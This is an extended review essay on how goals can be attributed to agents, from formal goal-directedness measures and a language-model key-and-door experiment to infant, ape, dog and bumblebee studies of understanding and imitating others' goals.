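A high score is evidence that an agent is directed at something, but not that it wants that thing for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect one thing only through another, its score for the intermediate thing is at least as high as its score for the final one. Suppose Anna can influence the door only by fetching the key, which somebody else then uses to unlock it. Her score for the key will be at least as high as her score for the door, even if she has no interest in keys.

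The method can also find a narrower goal than the agent's designer intended. In one experiment, simulated agents earned a reward for reaching any square in a region of one to four squares. As the region grew, their scores measured against the actual reward fell, because doing well by accident became easier. But the scores stayed high when the program could search for the best-fitting utility function, because the agents always went to the nearest rewarding squares and so looked as if they wanted only those.

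### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that such problems arise however precisely a goal is described. A mouse might want this particular piece of cheese, cheese of a certain kind, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. One can always add a further detail to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell whether the agent's goal includes that detail. They conclude that a score like MacDermott and colleagues' describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, rather than an objective property of the system.

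Rajcic and Søgaard give other examples of why it is hard to infer a goal from behaviour. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as a mouse wandering about. If there are two mice, one that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or may have a poor sense of smell, and the calculations needed to model such rivalries grow exponentially. Looking inside the agent may not help, since a mouse can be searching for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program couldn't identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. They acknowledge that this may be due to the kind of program they used.

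They are right that the observer chooses what to measure, and MacDermott and colleagues agree. Any fixed policy gets the highest possible score if its "goal" is to perform exactly the actions it performs, so they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. They describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. On that reading, it is not paradoxical that the mouse without cheese scores zero, because nothing it does could be evidence either way.

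But choosing the question doesn't determine the answer. Two observers who choose the same variables will calculate the same score from the same behaviour. Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse could be tested by experiment. An experimenter could swap the cheddar for cream cheese, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still goes. There will always be a finer distinction that nobody has tested, so an observer has to stop somewhere, and where she stops depends on what she wants to know, as it does when measuring a coastline. The example of the two mice shows that a goal can be very hard to calculate, but not that there is no fact about it.

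The disagreement is also narrower than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. They accept that the measures may be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would prefer to watch agents in simulations under varying constraints, much as Amin and Singh recommended, but they hope to do it without attributing goals at all.

Arghal and colleagues carried out the experiment that Anna's observer needed. They had a language-model agent cross a grid where it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its target, and it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent picked it up in only 17% of runs, so the key was mostly a means. In those 17%, the agent may have been drawn to keys as such, or it may have taken the key in case there was a door after all. Because behaviour can leave such questions open, Arghal and colleagues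 combined these tests with evidence from inside the model.

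## Understanding what another is trying to do

A man pulls at the lid of a box, but the lid stays shut. Someone watching him may understand more or less of what he is doing. Tomasello and colleagues distinguished three levels of this understanding, which they think children reach one after another.

At the lowest level, the observer sees only that the man moves by himself, unlike a kicked ball. She may know from experience that people who pull at lids often take something out afterwards. But she doesn't suppose that he has a goal, so she doesn't see it as a failure when the lid sticks. If he does something unfamiliar, she can hardly predict what will follow.

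At the middle level, she understands that he has a goal and will keep trying until he reaches it. She must also understand that he sees things, since he has to notice whether the lid has come up. She can then predict that he will pull again, or walk round a chair in his way, even if she has never seen him do so. At the highest level, she also understands that he considered other ways of opening the box and chose to pull for a reason.

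Tomasello and colleagues thought that infants see people as moving on their own by about 6 months, as pursuing goals by 9 months and as choosing among plans by 14 months. Their evidence for the last claim came from only one experiment, on imitation, in which an adult switched on a light with his head. There is much more evidence on whether infants and other animals understand that somebody is pursuing a goal.

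### Hands and dots

*Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) credits Woodward (1998) with the benchmark test. She showed infants a hand that crossed a stage and grasped one of two objects, and repeated this until they lost interest. She then swapped the objects. The hand either followed its old path, which now led to the other object, or took a new path to the same object as before. Infants looked longer when it grasped the other object, although they had seen that movement many times. Six-month-olds expected a human hand to return to the same object, but did not expect this of a garden-tool claw.

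Woodward took such results to mean that six-month-olds see human actions as directed at goals. Tomasello and colleagues preferred to say that these infants see the actions as *object directed*. To see them this way, an infant needs to know only that people move by themselves and that someone who has just reached for a ball tends to reach for it again. She needn't suppose that the person would notice if he missed. The hand in Woodward's test always got what it reached for, so the infants never had to distinguish trying from succeeding.

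The same caution applies to versions of the test with other animals. In *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions*, 22 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans watched films of a hand grasping one of two objects. After the objects changed places, the hand stopped halfway between them. The apes looked ahead to the object it had grasped before, not to its old location, but made no prediction when a mechanical claw replaced the hand. Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde (2014), in *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?*, found that dogs' looking times followed the infants' pattern when a person approached and touched an object, but not when a black box did.

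Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed infants a large dot jumping over an obstacle to reach a small dot, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then removed the obstacle, and the large dot either made the same jump or went straight to the small dot. At 9 and 12 months, the jump revived infants' interest but the straight path didn't. If they had learned only how the dot moved, the straight path should have interested them more, because it was new. Six-month-olds did not react to the jump in this way.

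The older infants apparently saw the jump as a way of getting to the small dot, so jumping made no sense once nothing stood in between. Inverse planning also relies on the expectation that agents take efficient routes to their goals. Tomasello and colleagues concluded that infants of this age understand at least that trying involves going round obstacles. The infants' expectation is stronger evidence than the reaching test provides, because remembering what the jumping dot did before would not lead them to expect the straight path. But an infant could expect that path without realising that the dot, or a person, checks whether it has arrived.

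### Failed attempts

When an action succeeds, what someone did is also what they were trying to do. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello (2008) therefore regard failures and accidents as the best tests of whether an observer understands goals.

Meltzoff (1995) let 18-month-olds watch an adult fail at several tasks. In one, the adult tried three times to hang a loop on a prong but let go too early each time, and the loop fell to the table. In another, the adult tried to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but a hand slipped off the end. The infants then had 20 seconds with the objects. Across five such tasks, they achieved the adult's apparent goal 80% of the time, about as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed (76%). Meltzoff concluded that the infants who saw only failed attempts had inferred what the adult was trying to do. Infants pulled the dumbbell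 apart less often when they had watched mechanical pincers, rather than a hand, slip off it.

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) found much the same at 18 months, with 72% after failures and 84% after successes, but 12-month-olds seldom produced the intended result after watching a failure.

The infants may not have needed to think about the adult. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected that the infants had worked out what to do from the objects, since a loop that keeps falling past a prong draws attention to the prong. They repeated Meltzoff's procedure with two new conditions. In the first, a screen hid the adult's action, so infants saw the loop beside the prong and then on the prong, but never saw anybody move it. In the other, added in a second experiment, the adult held the loop about a centimetre in front of the prong for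 ten seconds and put it down again. The infants averaged about 19 months old in the first experiment and 17 months in the second, with ten in each group. The table gives the average share of tasks in which infants produced the intended result.

| What the infants saw | Experiment 1, within 20 seconds | Experiment 1, as first action | Experiment 2, within 20 seconds | Experiment 2, as first action |
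|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| The adult failing | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| The objects before and after, with the action hidden | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| The parts held close together | Not included | Not included | 48% | 28% |
| The adult handling the objects in an unrelated way | 25% | 12% | Not included | Not included |

Within the 20 seconds, infants who had seen failures did not differ reliably from those who had seen only the objects before and after, or the parts close together. Huang and colleagues suggested that infants had learned what the objects could do by watching the failures, and had discovered the rest by handling the objects.

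The infants' first actions support this. Those who had seen the adult succeed usually went straight for the result, but those who had seen the adult fail usually didn't. They weren't trying for the result and missing, either. In the first experiment, only 6% of their first actions resembled the adult's near misses, while 58% were something else.

Meltzoff's pincers count against this explanation because they moved the dumbbell much as the hands had. But the pincers may have distracted the infants, and he tried them with only one of the five toys. The new conditions are also less neutral than they seem. An infant who has seen the loop on the prong already knows the result, so her success is little evidence of how another infant works it out from a failed attempt. An adult who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds looks much like someone who is about to hang it there. With ten infants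 in each group, the experiments could also have missed a moderate difference. The failed-attempt studies are weaker evidence than Meltzoff supposed, but Huang and colleagues didn't show that infants ignore the adult's goal.

### Unwilling or unable

Behne and colleagues (2005) gave infants nothing to take apart or put together, which avoided the problem of infants inferring an action from the objects themselves. An adult passed toys to an infant across a table, but now and then held one up without handing it over. Sometimes the adult was unwilling and teased the infant with the toy. At other times the adult tried to hand it over but dropped it or couldn't get it out of a container. In all these cases, the infant did not get the toy.

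Infants between 9 and 18 months old reached and turned away more when the adult was unwilling than when the adult was unable, but six-month-olds did not. Infants can't complete somebody else's failed attempt until well after nine months, but this task is easier. The infant has already received several toys, so she knows what the adult was trying to do and only has to work out whether the adult is still trying to give her one.

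Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, studied the same question in 12 zoo chimpanzees. An experimenter fed each chimpanzee through a hole in a clear panel and occasionally withheld the food. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, describes three conditions in which the experimenter was unwilling to give the food: he stared at it, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. Each was matched with two conditions in which he was willing but unable, and in which the food and his gaze moved similarly. Teasing was matched with dropping the food, so that it rolled back to him, and with trying to force it through a hole that was too small.

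The three unwilling actions looked quite different from one another, and each looked fairly similar to its counterparts in the unable condition, so an animal that responded only to particular movements should have grouped them wrongly. Overall, the chimpanzees begged and protested more, and left sooner, when the experimenter was unwilling.

The individual comparisons are less clear, because neither measure distinguished teasing from both kinds of inability. Völter and colleagues report that the chimpanzees begged and protested more in response to teasing than to a blocked hole, but not significantly more than in response to clumsiness. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsiness, but not significantly sooner than when the hole was blocked.

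Six capuchin monkeys and 21 horses also reacted differently to a teasing and a clumsy experimenter. Three African grey parrots distinguished teasing from a blocked hole, and 15 Tonkean macaques distinguished it from a barrier in front of the food (Canteloup and Meunier, 2017). But the parrots and macaques were not tested with a clumsy experimenter. Their results are easier to explain without assuming that they understood the experimenter's goal, because an animal can see a barrier. Three parrots are also too few to support any conclusion about parrots in general.

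In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, 51 dogs walked round a barrier to the experimenter sooner when she had failed to give them food because she was clumsy or blocked than when she had teased them with it. Völter and colleagues saw two problems with the experiment. The clumsy trials left food on the floor, and pet dogs often get to eat what people drop. The experimenter also said "ha-ha!" when she teased, "oops!" when she dropped the food and "oh!" when something blocked it, and the dogs may have learned at home what such sounds mean for them.

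Völter and colleagues therefore kept the dogs away from the dropped food, and their experimenter stayed silent with a neutral face. In the first of two experiments, each of 48 dogs had four 30-second trials with a teasing, a clumsy and a blocked experimenter, and she fed the dogs normally in between. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. Because people scoring video may see what they expect, the researchers also had a computer track the dogs' bodies from eight cameras.

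Across both experiments, with 96 dogs in total, the dogs were more impatient with an experimenter who was unwilling than with one who was unable, and the tracking data were consistent with this. The evidence is much stronger than that from the small studies of monkeys and parrots. Yet in a later phase the dogs showed no measurable preference for either experimenter. Tomasello mentions a similar result from Povinelli and colleagues (1998), whose chimpanzees didn't prefer a person who had accidentally spilled their juice to one who had deliberately poured it on the floor.

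These animals may still have noticed the difference, since an animal can know that someone tried to feed it without seeking her out. But a lasting preference for her would have been harder to explain as a reaction to the movements they had just seen.

### Rules about behaviour

A dog that waits for a clumsy person to feed it may understand that she is trying to, or it may have learned that food that keeps coming toward it usually arrives. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) defended the second type of explanation for chimpanzees. According to Call and Tomasello, this view holds that chimpanzees form "behavioural rules" that connect what somebody visibly does with what happens next, and have no idea of the goal behind the action.

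The objection is difficult to refute because nobody can see a goal. An ape that ascribes one to a person must first notice something visible, such as a hand pushing food against a hole. A sceptic can always suppose that the ape predicts the person's next action from the hand's movement, without ascribing a goal.

One possible reply is that rules soon become cumbersome. The chimpanzees saw nine types of action, three unwilling and six unable. Connecting each action separately with each of three responses, such as begging, banging and leaving, would take 27 rules. If the chimpanzees first judged whether the person wanted to feed them, they would need only 12 connections, nine from the actions to that judgement and three from the judgement to the responses.

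But the animal may be judging how likely it is to get food, rather than what the person is trying to do. "Unwilling or unable" experiments can't easily separate the two, because someone who is trying to feed an animal is also more likely to feed it soon. Völter and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect dogs to wait longer for an experimenter who was unable to feed them.

Call and Tomasello relied instead on the variety of the evidence. Seven of the ten types of study they listed measured how chimpanzees reacted to people or other chimpanzees, or what they expected those individuals to do. When a person reached in vain for an object, chimpanzees handed it over. When a competitor reached for food, they took it first. If a thief stole their food and another chimpanzee got it, they retaliated against the thief and not the receiver. Tomasello adds that all four species of great ape preferred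 a plastic egg that a person had tried to bite or bang open to one he had handled idly, but not if they knew that both eggs were empty.

A sceptic can invent a rule to explain each of these results, but the rules have little in common, and Call and Tomasello argue that there is no evidence that chimpanzees have them. A chimpanzee's estimate of how likely it is to get food doesn't explain why it would hand someone an object, though captive chimpanzees may have learned that people welcome this. It is more plausible that chimpanzees understand goals than that horses or parrots do, because the results for chimpanzees are varied, while the evidence on horses and parrots comes from a single type of test.

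In two of the seven types of study, the person's behaviour during the test was the same in both conditions, and only the earlier events differed. In one, a person did something ambiguous with a box that held food. Chimpanzees waited longer if the earlier events suggested that he was trying to open the box than if they suggested that he was playing. A rule about his present movements alone could not produce this difference, so a sceptic has to add a rule about context, for example that someone who has opened several boxes usually opens the next one.

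In the other three types of study, on imitation, chimpanzees raised by people completed actions that a person had tried and failed to perform, and copied deliberate actions more often than accidental ones. Call and Tomasello thought that rules couldn't explain these results, because a chimpanzee may use a rule to predict what a person will do next, but not to decide what to do on its own turn. This argument is a good reply to Povinelli and Vonk, but not to Huang and colleagues, whose explanation doesn't involve rules about people. If infants can get the idea of what to do with objects from the objects themselves, so can chimpanzees. The preference for copying deliberate actions is harder to explain in this way.

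Call and Tomasello also pointed out that most of the chimpanzee studies copy studies of infants, so anyone who explains all the chimpanzee results by rules should also deny that young children understand goals. Consistency requires the same standard for both but doesn't determine what it should be. Huang and colleagues applied a strict standard to infants and concluded that the failed-attempt test hadn't met it.

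A better test would give the animal knowledge that it could get only from its own experience. Suppose a chimpanzee learns by reaching that the hole in a red-framed panel is covered with clear plastic and the hole in a blue-framed panel is open. From a distance the holes look alike. One person then brings food up to the red panel and draws it back, and another makes the same movement at the blue panel. If the chimpanzee later meets both people at open panels and prefers the one who had been at the red panel, a rule about hands and food can't explain its choice. None of the "unwilling or unable" experiments described here had this design, and the dogs' lack of preference suggests that an animal might fail such a test even if it understood what each person was trying to do.

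Call and Tomasello describe an experiment on hearing in which chimpanzees first learned, in a different setting, that one small door was noisy and another silent. The doors were later put in two tunnels that led to food, beside a human competitor. She had her head between her knees and would grab the food if she heard a door open. From the first trials, the chimpanzees preferred the tunnel with the silent door. They had had no chance to learn which door would alert her, although they might have known from living in a group that noise attracts rivals.

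The sticky-mittens experiments with human infants have some of the right features, because the infants' own practice with the mittens changed what they expected of an adult who wore one. But the experiments used the reaching test, which an infant can pass without understanding that someone is trying to do something.

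## Copying the result or copying the method

A child watches her father open a jar. He taps the lid twice on the table, wraps a towel round it and twists. To open one herself, she has to decide how much of this to copy. The towel may improve the grip, or he may have needed it only because his hands were wet. The tapping may loosen the lid or may just be a habit. Her choice depends on what she thinks he was trying to do and which movements she thinks helped. What she copies can therefore be evidence of the highest of Tomasello's three levels of understanding, at which an observer sees that someone chose one means over another.

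*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) defines *emulation* as trying to reproduce the result of someone's actions without copying the details of how they acted. In *imitation*, the observer also copies some of those details. If the girl loosens the lid under the hot tap, she is emulating her father, and if she uses a towel as he did, she is imitating him. Psychologists call it *overimitation* when a learner also copies steps that contribute nothing to the result, which may be true of the tapping. In *enhancement*, a weaker effect, the demonstration only draws the observer's attention to an object or place, and the observer works out the rest alone.

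Sometimes the method is the goal, as it is for a dancer. *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) cites an earlier experiment in which 12-month-olds copied an adult's action when it was an end in itself, but not when it was a means to something else.

### A lamp lit with the forehead

Meltzoff (1988) showed 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 67% of the infants did the same, while none of the infants who hadn't seen her did. This was puzzling because using a hand is easier. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) suspected that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free. If she chose not to use them, she might have had a good reason for using her head.

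They tested this with 27 infants. An adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. In front of 14 infants, she wrapped it round herself and held it closed with both hands. In front of the other 13, she hung it over her shoulders and left her hands free. In both cases, she then lit a lamp with her forehead three times. The infants came back a week later and had 20 seconds with the lamp. The researchers counted a head touch if an infant's head came within 10 centimetres of it.

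Nine of the 13 infants who had seen free hands used their heads (69%), compared with only three of the 14 who had seen occupied hands (21%). The researchers published these percentages in 2002. The 2001 report gives 75% and 27%, but its counts and statistical test match the 2002 figures.

The argument that infants understand an adult's choice of means starts from the fact that both groups saw the same movement and the same result. Infants who simply copied either one should have behaved the same way in both groups. To treat the two cases differently, an infant has to consider an action the adult didn't take, pressing the lamp with her hand. If her hands were holding the blanket, that explains why she used her head, and the infant, whose own hands are free, doesn't need to do the same. If her hands were free, she passed up the easier method, so there may be something special about using the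 head.

Schwier, Tomasello and colleagues took this to show that infants understand other people's intentions as rational choices of plans. Gergely and colleagues made the slightly different claim that infants judge whether an action is an efficient way to reach a goal in the circumstances, which they could do without thinking about how the adult made her decision.

The infants' first actions complicate both interpretations. Every infant pressed the lamp by hand at least once, and nine of the 12 who used their heads had already lit it by hand, so they didn't need to use their heads to get the light. Gergely and colleagues suggested that they might have been trying to find out why the adult had used her head, or reminding her of something funny she had done the week before.

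### Was the blanket a distraction?

The adult's appearance also differed between the two groups. One group saw her with a blanket over her shoulders, and the other saw her wrapped up to the neck. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed that the odd sight of the wrapped adult had distracted the infants from what she did with her head.

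They repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game in which she kicked a ball. This gave the infants time to get used to her appearance and more evidence that she couldn't use her hands. In the other, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smileys on the table. If infants copy rationally, they should seldom use their heads in the first new condition and often in the second. If they are distracted, it should be the other way round.

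When the adult's hands were free, 10 of 14 infants used their heads, compared with 4 of 14 when she had just wrapped herself up. But when the infants had time to get used to the blanket, 11 of 15 did, about the same proportion as with free hands. With the smileys, 8 of 15 did, which was not reliably different from either original condition. Beisert and colleagues concluded that rational imitation could not explain the results. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012), a press release about the experiment, stated that the smileys had reduced copying considerably, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

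The result with the familiar blanket is much stronger evidence, because the distraction explanation predicted it and rational imitation predicted the opposite. But the warm-up may have changed more than the infants' attention. After watching the adult play a whole game without using her hands, they may have thought the game was to do things without hands. Some evidence also suggests that the infants in the 2001 experiment had noticed the head touch. Of the 11 who saw occupied hands and didn't copy, six pointed at the adult when they returned, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and colleagues thought that these infants remembered what she had done. They may have, but they could also have pointed because they recognised her or remembered that she had looked funny in a blanket.

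Posture may also explain the result. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, and in the original experiment the adult had her hands there only when they were free, so that version of her action may have been easier for infants to match to their own. Paulus and colleagues found that infants also copied her often when her hands were on the table but occupied, each holding a ball. Beisert and colleagues replied that posture can't explain why infants copied the adult in the familiar blanket, whose hands weren't on the table.

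### Showing and being seen

In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely answered these criticisms but gave up part of the original explanation. Ignoring the head touch and copying it had both counted as evidence of rationality, which made the explanation almost impossible to refute. It also didn't explain why infants who could already light the lamp by hand would go on to use a clumsier method. Pressing by hand always worked, but only about two-thirds of the infants who tried their heads lit the lamp that way.

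Their new explanation depends on the adult looking at the infant and calling her name, which leads the infant to expect to learn something useful about the lamp. She learns that touching it makes it light up. If the adult's hands are occupied, using her head is the best way for the adult to touch the lamp, and there is nothing more to learn. If the adult's hands are free, the infant concludes that one is supposed to touch this lamp with the head. Touching it that way becomes a subgoal, even though the infant doesn't know why it should matter.

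Király and colleagues tested this with 69 infants. The adult addressed about half of them as before. The others saw her from about two metres away while they played, and she never looked at or spoke to them. Infants she had addressed used their heads more often after seeing her with her hands free (65%) than with her hands occupied (24%). Among the others, whether her hands were free made no reliable difference. Király and colleagues argued that distraction couldn't explain why the blanket mattered only when she addressed the infants, because it should have been equally distracting in both settings.

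This reply is weaker than it seems. Király and colleagues measured how long infants looked at the adult, but an infant staring at the blanket would also have been looking at her. They didn't repeat the condition with the familiar blanket, and their own explanation seems to predict little copying there too, since the adult obviously couldn't use her hands. The head touch also wasn't limited to infants whom the adult had addressed. Fifteen of them used their heads, but so did 13 of the 35 infants who had merely watched.

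The way the infants copied is stronger evidence for a subgoal. Only three of the 28 first touched the lamp with their foreheads, as the adult had. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, and the other eight only brought their heads close to it. They apparently aimed to get their heads to the lamp and did so in their own ways. Király and colleagues therefore regarded this as a form of emulation. Whether a learner is copying a method or a result can depend on the level at which the action is described, just as opening a box can be a means at one level and a goal at another.

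In a second experiment, all the infants saw an adult whose hands were free. Far fewer copied her when she stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark than when it lit up. If it had lit up, they copied her about as often a week later whether or not she was in the room. This suggests they copied her because they had learned something about the lamp, rather than to please her.

### Younger infants and a failed replication

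Schwier and colleagues avoided the problem of the blanket by using a toy dog and a cardboard house. An adult walked the dog up to the door, made it pause and move forward twice as if to test the door, then had it jump into the house through the chimney. Sixteen twelve-month-olds saw this with the door locked shut, and another 16 saw it with the door wide open. The door was always open when the infants took their turn. Over two trials, 13 of the 16 who had seen an open door used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen a closed one.

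The adult looked the same in both conditions, so her appearance can't explain the difference. But the difference came mainly from the second trial and wasn't reliable in the first. Infants who had seen a closed door also found it open on their turn, so a simpler explanation may be that the change made the door more interesting to them.

In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017), Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues expected to replicate the original lamp result but couldn't. They tested 30 infants in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. The infants did learn the head touch from the adult, since 46% used their heads after seeing her do it, compared with only 2 of 41 who saw no demonstration. But whether they could see her hands made no difference.

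| Experiment | Hands free or visible | Hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, new blanket | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | Not tested | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Király and colleagues, infants addressed | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues, both settings | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

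With samples of this size, a difference as large as the original 48 percentage points is very unlikely, but Heimann and colleagues could have missed one of 20 points. They also left out the adult's shivering and her remark that she was cold, so infants may not have understood that she was holding the blanket for a reason. An experiment by Zmyj and colleagues used no such remarks but still found selective copying at 12 months, though not at nine. The 12-month-olds copied selectively only when the adult's hands were tied to the table, not when a blanket alone was used.

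The difference between free and occupied hands is real under some conditions, but small changes in the procedure can remove it. It is therefore not secure evidence for Tomasello and colleagues' claim that 14-month-olds understand that other people choose their means. The experiment with the dog and the chimney adds some support because it doesn't use a blanket, but not much, because the difference appeared only on the second attempt.

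### Needless steps

Older children often copy steps that seem pointless. Horner and Whiten compared them with chimpanzees, using a box with a hole in the top and another in the front. A person hit a bolt on top of the box, removed it and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where the stick hit a barrier and had no effect. The person then opened a small door at the front, put the stick in and pulled out a reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear, so an observer could see the stick hit the barrier.

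Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watched this and then tried it themselves. Horner and Whiten measured what share of the chimpanzees' stick insertions went into the useless top hole.

| Order of boxes | Opaque box (median) | Clear box (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque first (6 chimpanzees) | 59% | 6% |
| Clear first (6 chimpanzees) | 8% | 0% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box mostly stopped using the top hole once they could see that it led nowhere. Those that started with the clear box seldom used the hole even when the box was opaque, so they seem to have remembered what they had learned. Two further tests supported the idea that they understood the barrier. The median chimpanzee chose correctly 80% of the time when only one of two rakes could touch the food, and 75% of the time when a clear barrier blocked one of the rakes.

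Horner and Whiten interpreted the chimpanzees' behaviour as imitation with the opaque box and emulation with the clear box. Chimpanzees readily poke sticks into holes, so the demonstration may have shown them only where to poke. But the chimpanzees also copied something about how to open the front door. Those that had seen a person lift the door lifted it in a median of 96% of cases, compared with 33% for those that had seen a person slide it. This fits imitation better than enhancement, because both groups saw the person handle the same door.

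Sixteen children, about four years old on average, copied the needless steps, using both holes even when the box was clear. They did this although Horner and Whiten had told them they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and had left the room while they tried. Horner and Whiten took these precautions because children in a pilot study had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her.

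The chimpanzees did not necessarily understand the box better than the children did. A child may know that a step is unnecessary for getting the sticker and still think it is part of how one uses the box. Király and colleagues cite Kenward (2012), in which preschoolers copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary, because they saw them as norms. People eat with cutlery for a similar reason, although eating with the hands is easier. Children who copy in this way have two separate goals, getting the sticker and doing it properly, and the unnecessary step serves the second.

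Faithful copying is also useful when a learner can't see how a method works. A girl may soak dried beans overnight because her grandmother does, without knowing what the soaking is for. If she skipped every step whose purpose she couldn't see, her beans would be hard. Copying everything is sensible if the demonstrator usually knows more than the learner, because it can save much more time on other tasks than it wastes on a puzzle box.

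But some children may misunderstand what the needless step does. Lyons and colleagues proposed that when children watch an adult act deliberately on an object, they automatically see the action as causing the result. In one of their experiments, which Király and colleagues describe, four-year-olds stopped copying needless actions that broke the rule that one thing must touch another to affect it. This fits the idea that the children had copied the actions because they mistook them for causes, since children who saw them as a norm could have kept performing them. Social motives also matter. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank (2011), four-year-olds copied irrelevant actions more often when they got the apparatus from the adult who had performed them than when they got it from an adult who had used a shorter method.

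Leaving out the method is equally ambiguous, because a chimpanzee that does so may have recognised that a step is useless or may have paid attention only to the food. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results of a demonstration, while children often reproduced the actions. That difference alone doesn't show which group better understood why the demonstrator acted as he did. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees are more informative because they changed what they copied when they could see inside the box. But they only had to understand the box, not why a person would push a stick into a useless hole.

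### Apes raised by people

The lamp experiment comes closer to testing whether an observer considers the demonstrator's reasons, because the lamp stays the same and only the demonstrator's situation changes. Buttelmann and colleagues (2007) adapted it for chimpanzees raised by people. Beisert and colleagues report that these chimpanzees also copied selectively, which Buttelmann's team explained as rational imitation. If that explanation is right, chimpanzees can consider what another agent was free to do, and selective copying isn't unique to humans.

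Beisert and colleagues suspect that distraction could explain this result too, especially since a similar experiment found selective imitation in dogs. Their evidence comes only from infants, so it suggests this explanation for chimpanzees but doesn't establish it. The result also may not extend to other chimpanzees, because those that have lived with people have had years to learn when copying people is useful.

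### Bees that moved a nearer ball

In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Loukola, Perry and colleagues trained bumblebees to move a small ball to a particular place for a sugar solution reward. Other bees learned the task more efficiently if they had watched a live or model bee do it than if they had watched the ball being moved by a hidden magnet or had seen no demonstration.

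In another part of the study, each demonstrator had three balls at different distances from the target. She always moved the farthest ball because the researchers had glued down the other two, as Scientific American's *Bees Learn Soccer from Their Buddies* explains. When the observers had their turn, all three balls could move. Most observers got the same reward for less work by moving the ball nearest the target, even when that ball was black and the demonstrator's had been yellow.

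The biologist Ken Cheng told Scientific American that this looked like "goal emulation", in which an animal pursues the result without copying the action. The bees didn't copy the exact path or stick to the colour they had seen. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), bees that had seen the model push the ball forward preferred to pull it backward.

Much of this has simpler explanations. The bees didn't have to infer the goal from the demonstration because, as Loukola and colleagues state, they had already learned where the ball belonged. They only had to learn that a ball could be moved there. Watching another bee beside a ball may have drawn their attention to balls, and they then handled the one they came across closest to the reward. The magnet control shows that seeing a ball move helps less than seeing a bee move it, but this may be because another bee attracts more attention.

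The movement may not have been entirely new to the bees, either. In Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, the bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson points out that bees drag nesting material while walking backward, as they did with the balls. Bees without instruction also succeeded about 30% of the time, according to Scientific American. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* makes the same point about earlier experiments of this kind and uses a two-step puzzle box to test whether bees can learn from others what they couldn't discover alone. Success on that test would be better evidence of social learning, but an animal can learn a difficult method from another without understanding why the other used it.

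Bees have solved seemingly abstract problems by simpler methods before. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* describes a task that seemed to require a concept of spatial relations, but bees could solve it by scanning the parts of a picture one after another. A bee that prefers the nearest ball may likewise be following a simple rule about distance.

The glued balls resemble the blanket in the lamp experiment, since they forced the demonstrator to use the farthest ball. But Loukola and colleagues didn't compare her with a demonstrator who could have moved a nearer ball and still chose the farthest. If observers copied this second demonstrator's choice more often, they would show the pattern that Gergely and colleagues found in infants. If they took the nearest ball either way, they would be adapting their own means to the goal without considering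 the demonstrator's.

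## Shared goals and separate roles

Lena and Omar want to open a large box that slides about when anyone tries to cut it, so Lena holds it steady while Omar cuts. Tomasello and colleagues used a case like this to explain how their model of a single agent changes when two agents work together. Each person's goal now includes the other person. Lena wants the two of them to open the box, and she wants Omar to want that too. The means divides into two roles, and each partner has to keep both in mind, because holding the box helps only if someone is cutting it. The researchers called the capacity for such activities *shared intentionality* and proposed that only humans have it.

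Two people can have the same goal without sharing it. Lena and Omar might both want a box open, and each might know that the other does, while they race to open it first. Wanting Omar's company isn't enough for Lena to share a goal with him either. If she suggests that they go to the cinema, she wants him to come because he wants to, not because his mother made him.

Lena might also use Omar only as a means to her goal. She has a reason to get his help if she cares only about what is in the box and can't cut it open herself.

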